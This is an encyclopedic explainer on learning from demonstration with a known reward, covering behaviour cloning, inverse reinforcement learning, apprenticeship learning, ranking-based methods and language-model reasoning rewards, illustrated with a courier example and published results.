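# Learning from demonstration when the reward is known: improving on an expert instead of only imitating

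## What does it mean to learn from an expert when the reward is known?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task partly or wholly from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person driving a robot with a joystick, existing control software, or a programmer whose bug fixes are stored in a database. Much of the field uses these recordings as a substitute for a reward function, the rule that gives each attempt a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview of the subject, presents learning from demonstration as a natural approach when the reward is unknown, and gives autonomous driving as an example of a task that is much easier to show than to specify.

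Many tasks come with both demonstrations and a known reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained language models to repair faulty programs, using a dataset that contained both unit tests and human-written patches. When the reward is known, the learner can do more than copy the expert. It can compare its own attempts with the expert's and keep whatever scores better, so the expert need not be very good. The demonstrations' contribution is then less obvious, and depends on exactly what the learner knows at the start.

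### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each discrete time step, the world is in some state s, the learner picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each step, and the attempt ends after H steps, the horizon. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) write the problem as a tuple (S, A, T, H, D, R), where S and A are the sets of states and actions, T is the dynamics, and D is the distribution of starting states.

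In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, for example, Smart and Kaelbling (2002) taught a wheeled robot to drive down a corridor. The state was the distance to the end, the sideways position between the walls, and the angle to a target point ahead. The action was the turning speed, since a fixed rule set the forward speed. The reward was sparse, with 10 for reaching the end and zero everywhere else. A dense reward, which is nonzero at most steps, gives more information after each action, but Smart and Kaelbling considered it much harder to construct. Nobody had to write down the dynamics, meaning how a steering command changes the robot's position.

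A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The return is the total reward collected in one attempt, and J(π) denotes the return that π earns on average. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed as a and the policy in charge afterwards. A single equation links them:

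Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. (Many authors also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, which keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end.) Q-values give an exact meaning to "improving on an expert". Take the Q-values of the expert's own policy. If in some state another action has a higher Q-value than the expert's choice, then a learner that deviates there, and otherwise does as the expert does, will earn more on average.

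### Trial, copying and inference

In reinforcement learning the learner has no expert. It acts, sees the reward and the next state, and adjusts. Q-learning, the method that Smart and Kaelbling used, estimates every Q-value under the best possible policy. After each step it moves the estimate for (s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps that somebody else took, which is why it can use recordings of an expert. Sparse rewards are a problem because the learner has nothing to learn from until it receives the first one. When Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that steered at random in a ten-metre corridor, the fastest run took slightly over two hours to reach the far end.

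Behaviour cloning, by contrast, ignores rewards. It is supervised learning with recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct labels, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to those actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Practitioners call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, treats SFT and behaviour cloning as the same procedure. The training signal contains only what the expert did, so it doesn't show where the expert could have done better.

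A clone can also do much worse than its expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) traced this to supervised learning's assumption that test inputs resemble training inputs, which fails here because the policy's own actions determine which states come next. The resulting problem is called compounding errors. For example, a robot that drifts slightly towards a wall sees the corridor from an angle that no recording contains, steers worse because of it, and drifts further.

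Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much worse the clone can do than the expert. If the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost over H steps can exceed the expert's by as much as H²ε. Roughly, the chance of a first mistake somewhere in H steps is about Hε, and after it the clone may incur a cost of 1 on each of up to H remaining steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10, whereas it would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only a single step.

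Later theoretical results are less pessimistic in some settings and more pessimistic in others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models. They assumed a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same parameters at every time step and can represent the expert. Under these assumptions, they proved that the gap between learner and expert grows only linearly with the horizon when the reward at each step can be up to 1, and need not grow at all when the total return stays within a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap.

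The theoretical results are less favorable for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the ratio of the error during execution to the error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of any disturbance die out quickly by themselves. The result holds for every method that learns only from the expert's data and outputs a smooth, deterministic policy, and the paper explicitly includes offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recordings without making new attempts. This suggests that adding scores to an expert's recordings does not solve the problem by itself. Knowing the dynamics does help, since the proof depends on the learner not knowing them. Policies that commit to several actions at once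 also help, as does expert data that is spread widely enough. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar practical point that a low imitation error does not guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot meets in use.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as reinforcement learning with input and output reversed, since it takes behaviour as input and returns a reward function that best explains it. The learner can then optimise that reward in the ordinary way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that several reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy, so the inference is ambiguous. When the reward is known from the start, the learner doesn't need to infer it.

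### What "known" can mean

Researchers who write that the reward is known may have quite different things in mind.

In the most generous case, the learner has a formula for the reward that it can evaluate anywhere, including in states it has never visited. Abbeel and Ng (2005) assumed this, arguing that the reward usually comes with the task specification, while the dynamics are the hard part to specify. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) also gave the learner the structure of the reward. In one of their examples, a robot has to fetch coffee and then bring it to an office. If the learner knows that the reward has these two stages, it can compute what any movement would have earned before and after the robot had the coffee, and so learn about both stages from one experience.

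Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning works with less information than this, even though somebody had to program the reward. The learner treats the reward function as a black box and finds out the reward for an action only by taking it. The robot in the corridor, for example, could find out that the end was worth 10 points only by getting there, either on its own or with a person steering it.

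In a third case, which arose with language models, a program checks a finished answer. Damani and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as giving a solution 1 if it is equivalent to a reference solution and 0 otherwise. Equivalence may mean that a repaired program passes the same tests, or that a mathematical argument reaches the same final result. The checker works on any complete answer, including the expert's, and a new attempt requires only computation. But it cannot score a half-written answer or show which step went wrong. It can also make mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies checkers that accept responses that fail the intended task. A known reward is therefore one that the learner can obtain, even though it may be wrong.

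These differences determine which methods a learner can use. Planning inside a model of the world requires rewards for imagined states, so the learner needs either a formula or a second model that predicts rewards from those seen so far. Q-learning can work with only the black box, but it needs a reward for every step it trains on, so it can't use recordings that contain only states and actions unless a formula can fill in the missing rewards afterwards. RLVR needs only the final mark. Behaviour cloning and IRL need no reward in any of these forms.

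### Two meanings of "apprenticeship learning"

The term "apprenticeship learning" is confusing here because Abbeel and Ng used it under opposite assumptions one year apart. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), they define it broadly as learning from an expert, but they solve an MDP with the reward function removed. They assume that the dynamics are known and that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane, with unknown weights. Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, make the unknown reward part of the definition.

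Abbeel and Ng (2005) instead assumed that the reward is known and the dynamics are not, and used the teacher's demonstrations as the first data for a model of the dynamics. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010) extended this version to a wider range of environments in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*. Their teacher watches the learner and, after a poor attempt, may respond with a trace, which records the states, actions and rewards of the teacher's own attempt from the same starting point. They note that this differs from IRL because the learner sees the actual rewards and tries to maximise them. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison distinguish their work from both IRL and imitation because their agents are "allowed to enact better policies than their teachers and observe reward signals".

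The two versions also differ in what counts as success. The 2004 method matches the expert's average features, and the resulting mixture of policies has a value close to the expert's. In the 2010 protocol, the learner's value must not fall more than a small margin below the teacher's, but it can be any amount higher. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues count a trace as valid only if the teacher would have done better than the learner just did, so a learner is not penalised for outperforming its teacher.

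Set side by side, the main problem types look like this:

| Problem | Reward | Dynamics | Expert | Sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Formula | Known | None | Best policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Seen after acting | Unknown | None | Best policy |
| Behaviour cloning | Not used | Unknown | Recordings | Policy that acts like the expert |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Unknown | Known, or learned from trials | Recordings | Reward that explains the expert |
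| Apprenticeship learning, 2004 sense | Unknown weights on known features | Known | Recordings | Policy about as good as the expert |
| Apprenticeship learning, 2005 and 2010 sense | Formula, or seen after acting | Unknown | Recordings, or traces after poor attempts | Policy about as good as the teacher, or better |
| RLVR with demonstrations | Check of the finished answer | Known for a single written answer: each token joins the text | Written solutions | More correct answers, sometimes also in the expert's style |

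Robotics researchers were combining rewards with demonstrations before either meaning of the term took hold. Abbeel and Ng credit Schaal and Atkeson, in 1994, with an early example of a teacher's initial help making learning significantly faster. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a robot arm swing up a pendulum and found that mimicking the demonstrated motion was not enough. They planned a better motion using a reward function, but they learned that function from the demonstration, so the work falls outside the known-reward setting. Smart and Kaelbling (2000) come closer to that setting in *Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces*, where they bootstrapped a reinforcement learner from a small amount of human data.

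Their 2002 corridor robot learned in two phases. In the first, a person steered while the Q-learner passively observed states, actions and rewards. In the second, the learned policy steered and continued to learn. In one experiment the person drove "quite sloppily", often far from the shortest path, yet the robot's final performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best run that one of the authors could manage with the joystick. Training took about two hours, roughly the time that the randomly steering simulation had needed to find the reward once. The robot had clearly improved on its demonstrations, but it had not beaten a careful human driver, and the task was forgiving because the walls kept the robot from getting seriously lost.

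## How does this differ from inverse reinforcement learning?

Suppose a courier earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for every step. A recording shows an expert taking 7 steps, for a return of 10 − 7 = 3. A shorter road through a market square, which the expert went around, reaches the customer in 5 steps, for a return of 5. A learner uses this recording differently depending on whether it has the reward function.

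A behaviour clone learns to make the expert's turn at each corner, so at best it delivers in 7 steps and earns 3.

An IRL learner has to find a reward that explains the expert's route, and it usually assumes that the expert acts optimally or nearly so, which implies that something is bad about the short road. It might infer the same reward as above plus a penalty of 3 points for crossing the market square. The short road is then worth only 5 − 3 = 2, and the 7-step route is the best available. A learner that optimises this reward drives the detour and earns 3 under the true reward, like the clone. Unlike the clone, which has no recording to follow in a new town, the IRL learner can plan a route there, but it will also go out of its way to avoid every market square.

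A learner with the known reward compares 5 with 3 and takes the short road, as long as it knows the road exists or finds it by exploring. If the routes split at the starting point, the Q-value is 5 for turning towards the square and 3 for the expert's turn. The recording still helps, since it shows one route that certainly reaches the customer, but the learner doesn't have to treat it as the standard of good driving.

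### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The charge of 3 points was arbitrary. Any charge above 2 makes the detour the best route, and so do many rewards unrelated to market squares. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from worse ones. This rules out the all-zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb and doesn't show that the chosen reward is right.

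Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Suppose the courier gains an extra point for each block moved towards the customer and loses one for each block moved away. Without discounting, these points add up to the same total on every route, because all routes start and end at the same places. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and characterises all the transformations that do so in a given task.

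The ambiguity about the expert's reasons is more serious. The expert may have gone around the square because of a preference, but may also have missed the turn, obeyed a rule against driving there, or wrongly believed that the road was closed. The known reward shows that the detour cost 2 points. It doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. If there was a rule, the learner that takes the short road earns 5 and breaks it. (Inferring such rules and beliefs from demonstrations is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

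Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this problem precise. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For example, the courier's behaviour is consistent with hating to deliver parcels and being extremely bad at avoiding it.

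Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because some of the simplest ones are useless. One is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the expert did and 0 for everything else. They also show that for any reasonable explanation there is one of similar complexity with the opposite reward. Watching the expert in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve this. They conclude that IRL needs assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply, although they accept that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems. When the reward is known, R is fixed and only the planner is unknown, since many planners still turn R into a 7-step route.

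IRL methods get around this by assuming a particular planner, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model. The simplest model assumes that the expert is optimal. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the expert is more likely to pick better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. Real people deviate from both in systematic ways, for instance in how they discount the future and respond to risk. Skalse and Abate point to experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and to work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) on learners that are wrong about which options the person was choosing between, as with the courier who has never heard of the short road. Skalse and Abate note that the inferred reward has to match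 the expert's real intentions if the aim is to find out what somebody wants, but not if the aim is only to imitate.

### Feature matching and the expert's level

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method avoids the ambiguity by never needing the right reward. Its reward, a weighted sum of known features, can be written R*(s) = w* · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s as numbers between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights w* add up to at most 1. For any policy π, define the feature expectations

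μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)],

the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The value of the policy is then simply w* · μ(π). If the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

|w* · μ(π̃) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w* is at most 1. Since the bound holds for every permitted w*, the learner doesn't need to identify the correct one.

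To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It then repeatedly finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls below ε, some mixture of the collected policies matches the expert closely enough. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not the number of states. On a simulated 128-by-128 grid, their method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions directly.

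The absolute value in the bound means that the learner can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Suppose the courier's features are the number of deliveries and the number of steps, without discounting. The expert's totals are 1 and 7. Every policy that matches them earns 10 − 7 = 3, including one that takes 5 steps half of the time and 9 steps the other half. Always taking the 5-step road would count as a failure to match, even though it earns more.

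Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments show the same thing with a deliberately bad teacher. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. In that style, the collision feature averaged about 0.12 in the demonstration and 0.13 in the learned driving. In the careful style, it was practically zero for both. This is a success for a method meant to reproduce a style, but the learner would also have reproduced the collisions if the teacher had been trying to drive safely and was bad at it.

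### Beating the expert without a reward

A learner can sometimes do better than the expert with less than a full reward. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, kept the weighted sum of features but assumed that the designer knows the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of a feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad features so that more is always better, all weights are at least 0, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent that picks the weights:

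v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

Here ψ is a mixture of policies, and v* is the advantage over the expert that the learner can guarantee whatever the true weights are. v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy does at least as well as the expert. Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds a mixture whose value is at least the expert's value plus v* − ε. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't limit the learner to the performance of a poor expert.

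The algorithm begins with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The final mixture picks one of these policies at random. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

In the courier example, the learner only needs to know that deliveries are good and steps are bad, not that a delivery is worth 10 steps. The short road beats the detour on both features, because it takes fewer steps and, with discounting, an earlier delivery counts for more. So v* is positive and the learner takes the short road. If the designer adds a feature for crossing the market square but doesn't know whether crossing is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including the feature twice, once with each sign. The opponent can then punish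 the learner for crossing more or less than the expert, so v* drops to zero and the learner must avoid the square as the expert did.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. The policy learned by Abbeel and Ng's method had exactly the same collision rate, while the new method's policy drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. The other expert drove slowly and tried to crash, averaging 2.23 collisions per second. From this expert, the new method learned to drive at medium speed without collisions, the same behavior it learned with no expert. In that case, the improvement came from the signs of the features, and the demonstrations added nothing measurable.

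Rankings are another partial substitute for a reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which takes recordings ordered from worst to best. It trains a neural network to assign a reward r̂(s) to each state so that better recordings get higher totals. If G(τ) is the total predicted reward of recording τ, the model's probability that recording j is better than recording i is

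exp G(τⱼ) / (exp G(τᵢ) + exp G(τⱼ)),

and training raises this probability for pairs where j does rank higher. An ordinary reinforcement learner then optimises r̂. A single unequal pair is enough to rule out the all-zero reward. If the courier's recordings include a 9-step delivery ranked below the 7-step one, the network can pick up that fewer steps are better and extend the pattern to 5.

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games, learning from 12 weak recordings in most of them. In Breakout it scored 221 against a best demonstration of 32, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. In Q*bert it scored 32,346 against 800, even though the learned reward matched the true score poorly, because it had found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. These figures are the best of three training runs. The experiment used a known reward, the true game score, but only to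 rank the recordings. When paid workers ranked them by watching videos instead, their rankings agreed with the scores for between 63% and 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, did without human rankings. It cloned the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumed that noisier attempts were worse. The paper also gives a condition under which a learner with an inferred reward is certain to beat the demonstrations:

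J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy. On the right, ε_Φ is the distance between the learner's feature expectations and those of the best policy, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error of the inferred reward in any state. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 per state means the expert must fall short by more than 2 points before the guarantee applies. When the reward is known and correct, this error is zero, so the learner is guaranteed to improve on even a slightly imperfect expert if it optimises well enough.

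### Inferring a reward from expert reasoning

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models, where they can compare inferred and known rewards on the same task. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer next to an expert's and either tries to pick the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for identifying the expert's answer, the policy gets one when the critic picks the wrong answer, and both get a partial reward for a tie. The dataset needs the experts' answers but not their reasoning.

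*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) also uses the expert's written reasoning. Its critic is a separate model that scores individual tokens. A critic trained only to tell expert text from model text could rely on style, so the good examples also include the model's own solutions when their final answers agree with the expert's. The bad examples are model solutions that disagree and expert solutions with errors inserted. Scoring only the last token was usually better for training than scoring every token or every fifteenth token.

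The table compares SFT on the expert's solutions, reinforcement learning with the inferred reward, and reinforcement learning with the known reward, which checks the final answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers. For Fanconi and colleagues, the table uses the version of the inferred reward that scores only the last token. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro harder questions from many subjects. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

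| Source | Task and model | SFT | Inferred reward | Known reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Cai and colleagues | DeepMath (mathematics), Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | DeepMath (mathematics), Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Fanconi and colleagues | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Fanconi and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
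| Fanconi and colleagues | MedReason (medicine), Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |

Fanconi and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and dataset. With the best scoring interval for each, the inferred reward beat SFT in seven (the table shows the two exceptions). The known reward beat both methods in all nine, leading the better of the two by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points, which is sometimes within the margin of error. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the gap was about 3 points on Countdown, where checking an answer is easy, and 7 to 10 points on DeepMath, where the critic may have to solve the problem to judge the answer.

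The small gaps in Fanconi and colleagues' results should be interpreted with care, because their inferred reward is closer to a known one than it may appear. Their method compares the model's final answer with the expert's, which is almost what an RLVR checker does. When they removed this comparison in a test with a 3B model on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56% to 31%. However, their critic can also help locate errors within a solution, which a check of the final answer cannot do. After they planted a single error in a correct solution, the largest drop in the critic's score fell within seven tokens of the error in up to 86% of cases, against about 56% by chance.

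Neither method aims to beat the expert. Cai and colleagues' policy is rewarded when the critic classifies its answer as the expert's, so a recognisably better answer could be rewarded less. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a correct answer can't be improved on, but it matters more for poetry, which has no checker. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7B model's poems won 25% of comparisons with the expert's, up from 5.9% after SFT, but the expert still usually won. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge alongside the policy from reference answers, again without a checker or correctness labels.

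### When each assumption is reasonable

Assuming a known reward makes sense when the reward measures something people already care about and can compute, such as delivery time, a game score or whether a program passes its tests. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) doubts that inferring a reward is sensible in finance and other applications where the costs and rewards are "grounded in real things". An investor who wants to make money doesn't need to infer a trader's goal from the trader's decisions.

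Inferring the reward makes more sense when the goal is to behave in a certain way. Parr's example is riding a bicycle, where it is hard to say what the rider is optimising. For motorway driving, Abbeel and Ng could list what matters, such as keeping a safe distance and not changing lanes too often, but they didn't believe they could state the right weights. They also reported that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. A reward tuned this way depends on somebody's judgement of good behaviour, and it may be wrong in situations that nobody checked.

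For language models, whether the reward is known depends on whether a program can reliably check the answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RLVR as confined to domains such as mathematics and code because it needs a reliable checker. Cai and colleagues cite analytical writing and open-ended research as tasks where acceptable answers vary too much for a program to check, while examples of good work are plentiful. Many tasks have some goals that a program can score and others that are easier to demonstrate. A delivery company can compute a courier's travel time to the second, but considerate driving would be much easier to demonstrate than to score.

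## What do demonstrations add if the reward is known but the environment is not?

A courier that knows its reward function can compare the detour with the short road only if it knows that the short road exists, and the reward function doesn't include that information. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner faces the exploration problem because it has to try actions to find out what they do, and it can't tell in advance which ones are worth trying.

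Without a teacher, a learner usually explores on purpose. The E³ algorithm, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, steers the learner towards states and actions whose outcomes it can't yet predict, and starts to pursue reward once its model of the environment is good enough. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states (no faster than some fixed power of that number), but there can be an enormous number of states.

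### The combination lock

Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a lock that has n switches and opens at only one setting. Suppose the learner knows that opening the lock earns a reward. Every wrong setting earns the same, so a failed attempt rules out only that setting. The learner may need 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a million for 20 switches and a billion for 30. With a teacher, the learner can get the combination by watching the lock being opened once.

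The same holds for tasks that require a particular sequence of actions. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* points out that a novice might memorise such a sequence after one demonstration, while the experience needed to find it by accident grows exponentially with its length.

Some locks need more than one demonstration. Suppose that only some of the switches matter, and that those must be on. After the first demonstration, the learner assumes that every switch that was on is required. If the teacher later opens the lock with one of those switches off, the learner stops treating that switch as required. Every demonstration that corrects the learner rules out at least one switch in this way, so Walsh and colleagues (2010) conclude that n demonstrations are always enough.

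This learner is pessimistic. It may wrongly predict that a setting will fail, but never that one will work. On its own, it would never try anything new and would never open the lock. A teacher's demonstrations make the pessimism less harmful by supplying successes the learner would not have looked for.

### Fitting a model to the teacher's data

The 2005 algorithm of Abbeel and Ng, for a known reward and unknown dynamics, has five steps:

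1. Record the teacher doing the task N_T times, and average the returns to estimate how well the teacher does.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far. With a finite number of states, this is a matter of counting: if an action led to a certain state in 7 out of 10 cases, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.7. For continuous systems, use linear regression.
3. Compute a policy that is nearly optimal for the known reward in the fitted model.
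4. Run this policy k₁ times on the real system, average the returns and save the data.
5. If the average is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new data included.

The policy in step 3 always aims to maximize reward, so the algorithm never explores on purpose. When the policy fails, the failure supplies data that the model lacked. The algorithm uses the demonstrations only as a record of what followed each action and infers nothing from the teacher's choice of those actions. A learner can also draw inferences from the teacher's choices, as a later section explains.

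Abbeel and Ng proved that, with enough demonstrations and test runs, the loop ends with a policy π that satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(π_T) − α,

where π_T is the teacher's policy and α is any margin the designer chooses. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ. The number of rounds is at most polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, the horizon H, the largest possible reward R_max, and the numbers of states and actions. For continuous systems, the dimensions of the state and action and the size of the unknown coefficients replace those last two numbers.

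### Why the loop ends

The proof uses the Simulation Lemma, which limits how wrong a prediction of a policy's return can be when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose that for some set of state-action pairs, the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability of the next state. Suppose also that the policy stays within this set for a whole attempt with probability at least 1 − η. If Ĵ(π) is the return that the model predicts, then

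|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ H²εR_max + ηHR_max.

The first term arises because the model may diverge from reality with probability ε on each of H steps, after which up to H rewards may be wrong. The second term covers attempts that leave the well-modelled set. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, each term equals 1, so the prediction is off by at most 2 points out of about 100. The model can be completely wrong outside the well-modelled set, as long as the policy rarely goes there.

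The classic form of the lemma is very loose for larger errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this form counts the same misplaced probability again at each step, until the total exceeds 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns cannot exceed 100. If the model misplaces 5% of the probability at each step, the classic discounted bound allows an error of 495, which is more than the largest possible error and so rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr's bound gives 83, and they constructed a pair of environments that differ by exactly the amount their bound allows. A bound of 83 out of 100 is still close to useless, so a model for a long task has to be very accurate where the policy goes.

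Abbeel and Ng combine the lemma with two facts. First, after enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's return accurately and keeps doing so in every later round, whatever data the tests add. Second, the learner can run into badly modelled state-action pairs only a limited number of times, because each visit supplies data that improves the model.

Suppose the teacher's route earns the courier 3 points, and the model predicts this correctly. The planner picks a canal path that the model predicts will earn 6. Its choice must have a predicted score of at least 3, or it would have picked the teacher's route. In the test, the courier meets a locked gate and earns much less than 3. The prediction for the canal path was too high, and by the lemma this is possible only if the path has a reasonable probability of leading to a place where the model is wrong. The test has now collected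 data there. Each failed round therefore corrects part of the model, and only a limited amount of the model can need correcting.

The number of demonstrations required can be very large even if it grows only polynomially. For a toy task with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the formula in the proof gives about 17 trillion demonstrations to come within 1 point of the teacher with 95% certainty. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) never needed more than three rounds on a real helicopter. The theorem rules out exponential growth, but it doesn't predict how much data a particular task needs.

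### What the guarantee leaves out

The algorithm stops once the learner roughly matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher never turned towards the market square, and the fitted model treats that street as a dead end. The planner then picks the teacher's 7-step route, the courier earns 3 points in the test, and the algorithm stops without finding the 5-step road. If the model instead treats the street as open, the courier finds the better road on its first test. The theorem is consistent with both outcomes, so the learner can beat the teacher, but whether it does depends on what the model predicts about places where it has no data.

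The teacher doesn't have to be good. Abbeel and Ng's proof only needs the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones can provide this, as can bad demonstrations alone if they visit the states that a good policy would use. A student driver who wanders all over town may provide more useful data than a professional who always takes the same detour. To benefit from this, the designer would have to set a target above the student's own score, since the loop would otherwise stop once it reached that score.

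A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the real system exactly. The blog post on the paper raised a related worry about "double approximation", since the algorithm computes an approximate policy for an approximate model. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that where the model has little data, it may greatly underestimate the cost of an action, and a planner that looks for low costs will favor such actions.

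Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The task was to hover despite random forces and, in one version, a control delay that the linear model could not represent. Abbeel and Ng's loop improved on its first policy but then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attributed this to the lack of expert demonstrations after the first round. As test flights accumulate, the expert's share of the data shrinks, and a model that can't fit all the data ends up fitting the test flights.

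In each round, their version takes half of the data from the expert, or from another source that covers useful states, and half from the current policy. The learned policy eventually hovered the helicopter better than the expert did. The expert was a controller designed for conditions close to a perfect hover, so it was weak when noise pushed the helicopter away, which left room for improvement.

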